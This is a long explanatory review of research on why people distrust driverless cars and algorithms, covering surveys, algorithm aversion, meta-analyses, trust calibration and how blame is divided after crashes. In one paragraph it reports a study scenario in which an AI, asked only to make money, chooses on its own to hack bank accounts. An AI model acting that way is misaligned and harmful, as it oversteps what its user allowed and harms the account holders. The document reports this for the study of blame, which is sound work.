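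But loss of control explains much less about taxis. The American studies mainly compared being driven by a person with being driven by a machine, and people still required the machine to be safer. Passengers have no control over driverless trains either, yet the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that comfort with them rose while comfort with robotaxis fell.

A weaker form of the explanation could still be true, because a passenger can ask a human taxi driver to slow down. None of these studies varied that kind of influence while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could describe the same driverless taxi to two groups and tell only one group about a button that makes the car pull over.

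### Dread and unfamiliarity

Dread is the gut fear that a hazard provokes, apart from any estimate of how likely it is. Liu and colleagues measured it directly in two further studies, with 292 students at a Chinese university and 273 at a South Korean one. Each student imagined riding in either a human-driven taxi or a self-driving one. The researchers described both taxis as being as safe as human drivers are on average.

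The South Korean students rated their fear and dread at 6.4 out of 10 for the self-driving taxi and 3.5 for the human driver. They also trusted the self-driving taxi less (5.1 against 6.2), found its risk less acceptable (4.0 against 4.6) and were less willing to ride in it (4.6 against 6.1). The Chinese students showed the same pattern in fear, trust and acceptance of risk. They did not answer the question about willingness to ride.

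The researchers then estimated how much of each difference was due to dread and how much to trust. If dread explains why people avoid the machine, the gap in willingness should be smaller among people who feel equal dread. In South Korea it was, and dread accounted for about three times as much of the gap as trust did. In both countries, lower trust rather than dread explained why students found the risk less acceptable.

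So someone might agree that the risk of a driverless taxi is reasonable and still refuse to get in because the idea frightens them. Extra safety may not remove that fear. The South Korean students who heard about the taxi that was five times as safe trusted it as much as the other students trusted the human driver, but they reported more fear (5.4 against 3.5). The researchers didn't vary how much dread people felt, so these results suggest but don't prove that dread causes refusal.

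Unfamiliarity should fade as people get used to the cars. In the consumer poll that InsideEVs describes, 52% of people in Waymo's service areas leaned towards thinking robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere, though Waymo's choice of cities could also explain the gap. The students in China and South Korea had little chance to get used to the cars, so their dread may have come partly from having to imagine them.

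### News of rare events

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Shariff and colleagues note that about 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and that none of those deaths received nearly as much attention as the one caused by Uber's test car. Someone who remembers that crash but no particular crash caused by a human driver may overestimate how dangerous the machines are.

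The best support for this explanation comes from AAA's surveys, in which fear of riding rose around the time of the crash and later fell back, as it would if memory of the crash faded. But other events in those years, including a fatal crash involving Tesla's driving software, could also have affected that fear. To isolate the effect of news, researchers would have to show crash reports to a random half of their participants and then measure the level of safety that all of them required.

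Even then, a higher requirement wouldn't show that the news had misled anybody, because people learn quite a lot about a small fleet from an early death in it and almost nothing new about human drivers from one more death.

### Betrayal by a safety product

In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff proposed that people especially dislike being harmed by something that was supposed to protect them, which they called betrayal aversion. Shariff and colleagues describe one of Koehler and Gershoff's experiments, in which participants chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of being ineffective and another with a 1% chance of being ineffective and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself.

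Participants choosing between two vaccines tended to prefer the one that would leave more people unprotected or harmed. For every 10,000 people vaccinated, it would fail to protect 200, while the other would fail to protect 100 and harm one. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes a version of this choice with airbags, in which the safer airbag had a tiny chance of killing a driver who would otherwise have survived. More than two-thirds of participants avoided it and accepted almost double the overall risk of death.

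In a control condition with no betrayal involved, Koehler and Gershoff offered participants a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk. They chose the lower one, so they had not simply misread the numbers. The experiment is a cleaner test than any of the evidence on dread or news because only the source of the harm changed.

Emotion seems to cause much of the effect. Koehler and Gershoff (2011) found in *Safety First?* that more people chose the safer product when they saw the risks in pictures, when the product came with positive imagery, or when they were deciding for someone else.

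Self-driving cars could provoke the same reaction, since companies promote them as a way to prevent deaths. A car that swerves into a wall for no reason causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Shariff and colleagues therefore warn that promises of safety could worsen the public's reaction to crashes. The vaccine and airbag experiments don't establish this, because a passenger may think of a robotaxi as a way to get home rather than a safety device. Researchers could test the idea directly by advertising the same car to one group for its safety and to another for its convenience, then seeing which group required it to be safer.

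*Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, reports experiments in which participants were less willing to take a risk when the outcome depended on another person than when it depended on chance, even though the odds and payoffs were the same. The surveys show that people prefer a human driver to an equally safe driverless car, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the car seemed more like a chance device than a person. The results are consistent only if passengers treat the car as something that can let them down, as a person can.

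People also vary a great deal, so an average preference can hide a large minority with the opposite one. Aimone and colleagues had 56 students play a game for money against either another player or a random draw, and asked what chance of a good outcome they would need before taking the risk. About 45% needed better odds from the person, 32% needed better odds from the random draw, and 23% needed the same odds from both.

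### When more safety doesn't help

The explanations so far apply only to people who would accept a car if it were safe enough, not to the 42% who would refuse a perfectly safe one. Some of that 42% probably object to lost jobs or want a person in the car. Shariff and colleagues suggest companies should talk less about safety and more about benefits such as an easier commute. Money doesn't seem to persuade many people, though, since only 19% in the survey that CoMotion describes said a $5 price difference would lead them to choose the autonomous cab.

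Other people may refuse because they don't believe the assurance. In a Gallup poll, 58% of Americans thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human-operated vehicles, while 19% thought so of driverless ones. A respondent who holds the majority view may read "90% safer than the average driver" and assume the real figure is much lower. She would then seem to require more of a machine than of a human, when she actually applies the same standard to both and doubts the machine's figures. The American studies can't rule this out, because the researchers never asked participants whether they believed the safety levels in the question.

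Passengers often ride in robotaxis without believing that the cars drive better than a person, even though survey respondents say they need a machine to be safer than a human. CBT News' *New J.D. Power study reveals most consumers still uneasy about robotaxis* reports that almost 60% of riders and non-riders agreed that a robotaxi is no more capable than a human driver. Some of these riders may have been curious, and others may have wanted a quiet trip.

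## How trust changes after a machine makes a mistake

Trust tends to fall further after a machine fails than it rises after the machine succeeds. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment in which people looked at a series of images and then tried 40 times to pick out one they had seen. Each time they answered alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and rated their trust in the aid. Wrong recommendations changed trust more than correct ones did, and trust dropped further when the final answer was wrong too. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found a similar asymmetry when participants supervised a system with the help of an aid that identified faults, a task closer to running a plant.

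It can be reasonable for trust to fall more after a mistake than it rises after a trip without one. Suppose a good driver makes a noticeable mistake on 1 trip in 100, a bad driver makes one on 10 trips in 100, and a passenger thinks their driver is equally likely to be either. After a trip without a mistake, the chance that the driver is good rises from 50% to 52%. After a trip with a mistake, it falls from 50% to 9%. The calculation is the same whether the driver is a person or a machine, so a sharp fall in trust isn't evidence of bias against machines. To demonstrate bias, researchers have to show that similar mistakes reduce trust in a machine more than they reduce trust in a person.

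### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how trust changes after a machine makes a mistake. In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

One group first made 15 predictions and saw how far off each one was. Another group saw the model's predictions and their errors, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's for the next ten students, earning $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

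Among participants who saw both the model's results and their own, the model was more accurate, with an average error of 23 percentiles compared with their 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had also seen that it was more accurate than they were. Seeing their own errors didn't make people significantly less likely to choose their own predictions. Average confidence in the model fell from 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale among those who saw only its results. Among those who saw only their own results, confidence in their own predictions fell from 2.7 to 2.5, a drop small enough to be chance.

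The same pattern appeared when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, although their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Wounded pride can't be the whole explanation either, because in the last experiment people chose between the model and a stranger, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it.

Some of the lost confidence came from people correcting estimates that had been far too high. In one of the airline experiments, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right and people got 2. People who had seen the model's results expected it to get 15 right, and people who had seen only their own results expected to get 8 right. These estimates still favoured the model, so anyone who wanted the bonus should have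 chosen it. But even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, seeing its results reduced the share who chose it from 63% to 55%.

This model is off by 23 percentiles on average, so people repeatedly see it make mistakes, whereas most driverless taxi rides probably end without the passenger noticing one. This may be one reason people who have ridden in driverless cars are more comfortable with them than people who haven't. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors are hidden or very rare, and they did not test a machine that was many times more accurate than a human.

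### Algorithm appreciation

Other experiments have found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half that it came from other people.

The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, from 0 (no change) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.45 when the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed that a man weighed 183 pounds would therefore move to 174 on an algorithm's advice, but only to 177 on other people's. The man weighed 164 pounds, so the larger move made the guess more accurate.

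People also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people when they predicted song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues described the attraction study to 119 researchers, most of them specialists in judgement and decision making, who on average predicted that people would prefer the human advice.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's experiments, people who had seen no results also chose the model more often than the human. People may think well of an algorithm until they see it make errors. This explanation is incomplete, because Logg and colleagues also cite an experiment on logic problems in which people still preferred a computer's advice after it had made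 a mistake.

Seeing a machine make a mistake doesn't explain why so many people distrust driverless cars they have never seen make one. News of crashes may be part of the reason, and people's belief in their own expertise may be another. In experiments, people favored an algorithm's advice less strongly when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters took less of its advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Most American drivers think they drive better than average, while few people consider themselves expert at guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph, one of the tasks in the experiments, so people may be less willing to defer to a machine on driving.

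### What hundreds of experiments show together

Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies, with about 82,000 participants, in the meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?*. They proposed that people prefer AI to a human when the task doesn't call for personal treatment and they think the AI is more capable, and otherwise prefer the human.

When both conditions held, people favoured AI by a Cohen's *d* of 0.27, and when either failed, they favoured the human by 0.50. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If one person who judged the AI and one who judged the human were picked at random, the person judging the AI would give the more favourable answer about 58% of the time in the first case, and the person judging the human would do so about 64% of the time in the second. With no overall preference, both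 figures would be 50%. These are noticeable preferences, but many people don't share them.

According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), patients often prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI system for identifying skin cancer, because they want somebody to consider their unique circumstances. However, *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed an influential set of medical experiments and found that people preferred the human only when the two had equal track records. They clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better.

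A taxi ride needs little personal treatment, so if Qin and colleagues are right, attitudes to driverless cars should depend mostly on whether people think the cars drive better than humans. In a YouGov poll, only 7% of Americans said a driverless car was currently the safer ride. For tasks that need little personal treatment but where AI seems less capable, Qin and colleagues found an average preference for the human of 0.47 to 0.70, depending on the method. MIT Sloan explains that a group of coders rated AI's capability and the need for personal treatment in each task. This is a weakness because the coders may have seen the tasks differently from the participants.

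Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from about 76,000 people. They found a small average preference for humans (0.21), which varied widely by kind of AI, area of use and period. Negative numbers in the table mean that people responded less favourably to AI than to a human.

| Group of results | Average effect (*d*) | Number of results |
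|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.21 | 440 |
| AI described as a robot | −0.83 | 13 |
| Transportation | −0.80 | 7 |
| Law and public safety | −0.45 | 28 |
| Healthcare | −0.19 | 55 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 | 167 |
| Published 2015–2019 | −0.42 | 97 |
| Published from 2020 | −0.12 | 300 |

The figure for transportation rests on only seven results, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −1.5. Resistance was also somewhat greater for decisions with serious consequences (−0.28) than for minor ones (−0.17), but that gap could be due to chance.

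The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest resistance to AI with a body, while Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated physical robots more than disembodied algorithms. The choice of studies may explain the difference. MIT Sloan's example of an appreciated robot is one that works in a restaurant, and people's feelings about such a robot are a poor guide to how they feel about a two-tonne car.

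Resistance to AI has shrunk over time, most of all in judgements of its competence. In studies published from 2020, people rated AI about as competent as humans (0.02) but were still slightly less willing to use it (−0.19). Driverless cars may be an exception. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that American drivers' trust in highly automated vehicles fell between 2019 and 2025.

Very little of this research involves physical danger. Transportation accounts for fewer than 2% of the results that Zehnle and colleagues analysed, and about 90% of their results came from studies that only described the AI to participants in writing. Qin and colleagues included more than 80 articles, but only three have titles that are plainly about self-driving cars or being driven by automation. Most of the others concern topics such as hiring, news, medical advice and customer service. The meta-analyses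 are good evidence that attitudes depend on the task, but weak evidence about how people respond to a machine that could kill them.

### Expecting machines to be consistent

In four of their experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with the human forecaster. Participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but that the human was better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

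These beliefs could explain why people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after an error. A person who misjudges one student may have been tired, and may do better next time. If a machine always works in the same way and can't learn, it will repeat the error whenever the same situation comes up. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites an experiment by Berger and colleagues that supports this explanation. After bad advice, people reduced their reliance on an algorithm more than on a person, unless the algorithm could learn.

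The belief that machines don't learn describes the simple statistical model in Dietvorst's experiments well, but it describes a fleet of driverless cars poorly. After one car makes a mistake, engineers can correct the software and update every car, whereas a human driver who learns to watch for a badly marked junction teaches other drivers nothing. However, a software update can also introduce new faults.

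*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence against this. A passenger who thinks this way and sees a self-driving car hesitate at a roundabout may conclude that it is also bad at spotting cyclists.

### Errors on easy tasks

Some errors damage trust more than others. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), a paper on software that detects people on railway tracks, explains that humans judge what an AI can see by what they can see themselves, so they tend to underestimate a detector's reliability when it fails on images that look easy to them. The evidence includes a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues.

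In that study, people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. The aid missed targets only on difficult trials for some people, and on easy trials for others. Those who had seen it miss targets on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. As a result, they performed worse overall.

When a person fails at something easy, it is reasonable to doubt their ability more generally. Someone who can't add 7 and 5 probably can't do calculus, and a driver who fails to notice a stopped school bus is probably drunk, distracted or incompetent. But software can fail at one task and still be excellent at others. *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), on the blog Marginal Revolution, describes a study by Raux and Dreyfuss in which people concluded too much from an AI's failures at things humans find easy, and too much from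 its successes at things humans find hard.

A newer experiment casts some doubt on how much this affects behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

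More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who saw easy errors bid only slightly less than people who saw hard ones (23 cents against 25), and the difference could have been due to chance. Easy errors did lower the expectations of AI that people reported in a questionnaire. Among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, five easy errors also led to lower bids than five hard ones.

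Anthis and colleagues suggest that participants could easily see which diagrams the tool got wrong, so they could predict its errors even though the pattern was odd. If that is right, people can accept a machine whose weaknesses differ from their own, provided they know what those weaknesses are. Passengers in a driverless car rarely do. When a car wrongly drives past a school bus, they can't tell whether its software has one narrow gap or many, and finding out could put people at risk of injury, while the study put only 50 cents at stake.

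### From one machine to all of them

People also judge other machines by one machine's failure. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, Longoni and colleagues told people about a failure by either an algorithm or a person doing government work, such as allocating disability benefits. Participants then judged how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to fail. They generalised more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person.

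The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to see members of groups they don't belong to as alike. They asked 300 people to rate how far various agents belonged to the same group as they did, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.3 for humans and 1.9 for algorithms. Someone who hears that an algorithm miscalculated a payment may think that algorithms can't do the job, whereas they would put a clerk's mistake down to that clerk's carelessness.

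On this account, the 2023 crash of a Cruise driverless taxi could have reduced trust in Waymo, a different company that was not involved. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments involved benefits and fraud checks rather than cars.

How reasonable it is to generalise from one machine's mistake depends on which other machines are included. Two Waymo cars run much the same software, so a mistake by one is strong evidence about the other, far stronger than one taxi driver's mistake is about another driver. It is weaker evidence about another company's cars, because the software, sensors and testing differ, although companies that use similar methods may share weaknesses. People therefore have good reason to trust a company's whole fleet less after one of its cars crashes, but they are wrong to lose as much trust in every other company's cars.

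### Control, oversight and explanation

Giving people a little control over a machine can make them much more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test and offered them a model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept its predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use it. That share was 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions.

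People who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles changed them by fewer than 5 on average. They also earned more than people who had to use the model unchanged or not at all, because more of them used it. In later experiments, how much people were allowed to adjust the predictions hardly affected their willingness to use the model, and those who could make adjustments did not lose confidence in it after seeing it err.

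A passenger could have this kind of limited control over a driverless taxi by choosing a gentler driving style or asking the car to pull over. Letting passengers take the wheel would be riskier than letting people adjust a forecast, where a bad change costs a few cents. A frightened passenger who grabs the controls could cause a crash, and one told to supervise the car may stop paying attention.

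Human oversight can help as well. Longoni and colleagues found that people generalised less readily from one algorithm's failure to another when a human oversaw the algorithm. Zehnle and colleagues collected results that are consistent with this. The preference for humans over AI was 0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and only 0.05 when its autonomy was limited.

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. It found a small average effect of 0.23. This means a random person who received the treatment would be more favourable towards the algorithm than a random person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55, or about 65%. The researchers single out two approaches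 as promising: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and presenting the task as more objective.

Explanations seem to do little to reduce people's preference for humans over AI. In the data that Zehnle and colleagues analysed, people preferred humans by 0.22 when the AI came with an explanation and by 0.21 when it didn't, though only 13 results involved explanations. Most of these explanations described how an AI works. Explaining why it failed and what its developers have changed might do more. Berger's finding about algorithms that can learn is a reason to think so, but a company's claim to have fixed a fault justifies more trust only if the fix works.

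### Raising trust and calibrating it

In most of these experiments, a treatment counts as a success if people use the algorithm more. This makes sense when the algorithm is always the better choice, as it was in Dietvorst's experiments, but it is a bad measure for a machine that is better in some situations and worse in others. More trust would not have helped the people who followed a robot through a smoke-filled corridor minutes after watching it go into the wrong room.

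In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that the aim should be for people to rely on AI appropriately rather than as much as possible. More information helps only if it lets people tell reliable systems from unreliable ones or shows them when to object. Information that merely reassures people can make their judgement worse.

Suppose a driverless car is very reliable on city streets but poor at handling roadworks on freeways, and a rider's trust in it is 50 out of 100 in both places. Reading in an advertisement that millions of people love the car might raise both figures to 70. Seeing a map of where the car has had trouble might instead raise her trust to 70 on city streets and lower it to 20 on freeways. Her average trust would fall to 45 with the map, but only the map would help her decide when to use the car.

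The same distinction applies to partial control. Dietvorst's participants were content with very small adjustments, so a company might reassure passengers with a button that does almost nothing. It could also keep trust high by hiding its cars' mistakes, since people are more willing to use algorithms when they don't see them err. A company that discloses mistakes may lose riders, and so may its competitors, but without disclosure nobody outside the company can know how much trust the cars deserve.

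Researchers can test for calibration by measuring trust separately in situations the machine handles well and those it handles badly. A treatment that improves calibration should widen the difference in trust between them. Madhavan and colleagues recommended telling operators specifically what an automated aid can't do, so that they can compare its accuracy with their own. For a driverless taxi, that would mean telling passengers which roads, weather and situations it still handles badly.

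## Who is blamed when a machine or a person causes harm

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, owned by General Motors. It braked but still hit her, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Kropka, 2023, *“Cruise”ing for “Waymo” Lawsuits*). Dashcam video shows that both vehicles had a green light, according to a case study from the University of San Francisco (2024).

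The question of who was responsible for the woman's injuries could mean several things. One is causal responsibility, the part that someone or something played in causing the harm. The human driver caused the first impact and, indirectly, the second, while the taxi caused the dragging by pulling over. The woman's decision to cross was also a cause.

Blame is the judgement that someone acted wrongly or carelessly. Something can cause harm without deserving blame, as when a falling branch kills a person. In the Cruise crash, a reasonable observer could blame the human driver for fleeing and Cruise for its taxi dragging the pedestrian, but nobody at Cruise for the taxi initially hitting her.

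Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept punishment. A victim can collect compensation only from someone who can be found and can afford to pay. Cruise was therefore a more promising defendant than a driver who had disappeared, regardless of which of them deserved more blame.

People mostly lost trust in Cruise. California took away its licence to run driverless cars that month, according to The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was...* (2024). A human driver had hit the pedestrian first, but that probably made few people trust human drivers less.

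### The same crash with a human or a machine driving

Researchers usually test whether people blame machines more than humans by describing an imaginary crash, telling some participants that a person was driving and others that a machine was, and comparing their answers. The results seem to conflict, partly because the studies describe different crashes.

Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people about a collision at a busy junction, deliberately leaving its cause unclear. Either a taxi driver or a self-driving car had hit another car and injured the person in it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the self-driving car's blame at 64 and the taxi driver's at 60.

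Participants then read five pieces of evidence, such as whether the crash was foreseeable and whether the driver or car had tried to prevent it. Average blame rose to 73, but the difference between human and machine was no longer detectable. People may have relied on their general doubts about driverless cars when the first description left out details, and relied on those doubts less once they had facts.

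In a 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues report experiments in which British residents read about a vehicle that crossed the center line to get around an obstacle and then hit or nearly hit another road user. The driver was either a human professional or an autonomous system, each with a perfect safety record.

In the first experiment, with 129 people, the manoeuvre was legal. Participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human in emergencies, such as when a pedestrian stepped into the road, but not in calmer situations, such as when a cyclist was holding up traffic. In the second experiment, with 152 people, the vehicle illegally crossed solid double lines. Participants then blamed the system more in both urgent and calmer situations, rating its blame at 4.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the human.

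The researchers suggest that people judge a legal manoeuvre by how well the driver carries it out, and that they expect a machine to react faster than a person in an emergency. When the manoeuvre is illegal, people may instead ask whether the driver should have attempted it, and they expect machines to follow rules.

A third experiment casts doubt on the second half of this explanation. In it, the vehicle obeyed the law and stayed in its lane, sometimes with bad results, and 171 participants still blamed the machine more than the human. If they had mainly wanted machines to follow rules, they should have blamed it less. The differences between human and machine were small in all three experiments.

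Expectations about ability explain another result better. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2024) found that people blamed the driverless car more than the human in five of six crashes. They blamed the human more in the sixth, where a car passed a stopped bus and hit pedestrians crossing in front of the bus. A person can guess that a stopped bus means people on the road, and a follow-up experiment confirmed that the reversal depended on how well a human could have foreseen the danger.

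People are more likely to blame the machine when they know little about a crash or when avoiding it takes quick reactions, and more likely to blame the human when avoiding it takes common sense. When one party has clearly broken a rule and the other hasn't, it may hardly matter which is the machine. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine acted independently, in settings that included driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and they blamed humans and machines about equally for doing so.

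Blame is a poor measure of trust. In the experiment with legal manoeuvres, Zhang's participants trusted the human driver much more than the autonomous system (7.3 against 5.2 out of 10), even in the calmer situations where they blamed the two about equally. People who already liked driverless cars trusted the system more after reading about it, but they didn't blame it detectably less. So even if a company convinced the public that its car wasn't at fault for a crash, people might still be unwilling to ride in it.

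### When a human and a machine share control

People tend to blame a machine less when it shares control with a human. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked Americans about cases in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake.

When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants put most of the blame on the second driver, whether human or machine. When the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more than the machine, whichever was the main driver.

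A machine that drove alone and killed a pedestrian received 76 points of blame out of 100. It received 60 when it made the same mistake with a human supervising, and 49 when it was the backup for a human driver. The gap in blame between human and machine was about 17 points in the first two experiments. In the last experiment, a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read realistic newspaper reports, and the gap was less than 3 points, so the effect may be modest outside the laboratory.

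*Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) surveyed two groups of British residents, 321 and 1,042 people, about AI in air traffic control rooms and in cars. People generally blamed the AI more than the human. When the AI worked as a trainee alongside a human, they blamed the human more, as they would normally blame a trainee's supervisor.

Other research appears to contradict Awad's. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver When Accidents Happen* describes a study in which people put more blame on the automation and its manufacturer than on the human driver of a partly automated car. Mei and colleagues cite work by the same researchers, Liu and Du, as evidence that people blame AI more than humans for similar mistakes. Both findings could be right, because comparing a machine's mistake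 with a similar human mistake is different from dividing the blame when both err at once.

Blame also depends on how much the machine decides for itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI that hacked bank accounts. When the user had told it to make money by hacking, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user received 50 and the AI 74. Bank fraud is very different from driving, but the same effect may explain why people blame a supervised machine less than one that acts alone.

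### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the system and the company that built it.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the public takes a driver's lack of control into account when assigning blame. Participants recognised that partial automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. The researchers call this mismatch a culpability gap, according to TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control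 published in AI and Ethics*.

People may blame a driver for an AI's mistake even if the driver wasn't supervising it. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control. Most of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted the option to take control of a driverless car. Having that option might reassure them during the ride, but it could also make others more likely to blame them after a crash.

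People sometimes blame those who had no control over the machine. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people hold the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for a crash than passengers in ordinary taxis. Participants expected the occupants to have foreseen what could happen if they used a driverless car, though they didn't think the occupants had more control than the taxi passengers.

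The problem could be worse in jobs where supervising the machine is only one of the duties. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) points out that the crew of a self-driving ambulance might have to treat a patient while watching the road. If the ambulance crashed while a paramedic was restarting someone's heart, it would be unfair to blame the paramedic for looking away.

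Not every human who takes the blame is in a moral crumple zone. The idea applies best when the person had too little time, information or spare attention to prevent the harm. A driver who agrees to watch the road and then watches a film has done something wrong, even if boredom makes it predictable. The driver's fault doesn't excuse a company that relies on people to do something they are known to be bad at.

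In 2025, a Miami jury divided the blame for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. The driver was using Autopilot and had taken his eyes off the road before the crash. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla, according to the website AI Standard of Care. This matches Awad's finding that people blame the human more when both err, although one verdict can't confirm it.

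The jury assigned most of the blame to the driver, but Tesla was liable for about $243 million of the $329 million award, or 74%. Tesla owed 33% of the $129 million in compensation, or about $43 million, matching its share of the fault. The jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

### Blaming the company

When a car crashes with nobody driving, people look for someone other than the car to blame. Stojilović and colleagues also asked participants how much they blamed others connected with the crash at the junction.

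| Party | Blame when a person drove | Blame when the car drove itself |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi company | 35 | 68 |
| Driving instructor | 21 | not asked |
| Manufacturer | not asked | 66 |
| Programmer | not asked | 71 |
| Injured person in the other car | 21 | 26 |

Blaming a programmer more than a driving instructor makes sense, since an instructor doesn't decide how a former pupil drives years later. The extra blame for the injured person is harder to justify, since that person behaved the same way in both cases. Stojilović and colleagues suggest that participants looked for causes outside the vehicle, perhaps because they thought a self-driving car was less likely than a person to make a mistake.

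People may even hold a company liable when its car wasn't at fault. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied crashes that a driverless car had not caused. Participants focused mainly on the fact that the person inside had no control. They assumed that this person would have avoided the crash if he or she had been driving, and concluded that the technology had prevented that. As a result, they judged the driverless-car company more liable than either the maker or the driver of an ordinary car in the same position.

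People may judge a driverless car unfairly by comparing it with an imaginary driver who is always alert. If a drunk driver runs a red light and hits a driverless taxi, for example, a passenger might think, "I would have seen him coming and braked." She might have, but she might also have been looking at her phone.

In answers it prepared for journalists about the Cruise crash, the company argued that a human would probably not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, The Autopian reports. Cruise had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because she landed in front of the car with almost no warning. However, a human driver who had just hit someone would probably have stopped and looked for her before pulling over, so the same comparison counts against Cruise for the dragging.

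De Freitas and colleagues also found that people who distrust driverless cars are more likely to reason in this way. If their distrust leads them to blame the company for crashes it didn't cause, each crash may then seem to justify that distrust.

### Intentions and outcomes

César Hidalgo studied how more than 6,000 Americans judged humans and machines, and he proposes a simple rule: "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." In one example from *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference*, a car swerves to avoid a falling tree and runs over a pedestrian. Participants considered this more harmful and less moral when the car was driving itself. In another scenario, where an attempt to evacuate a town before a tsunami failed, participants judged the attempt positively if a human had made the decision and negatively if a machine had.

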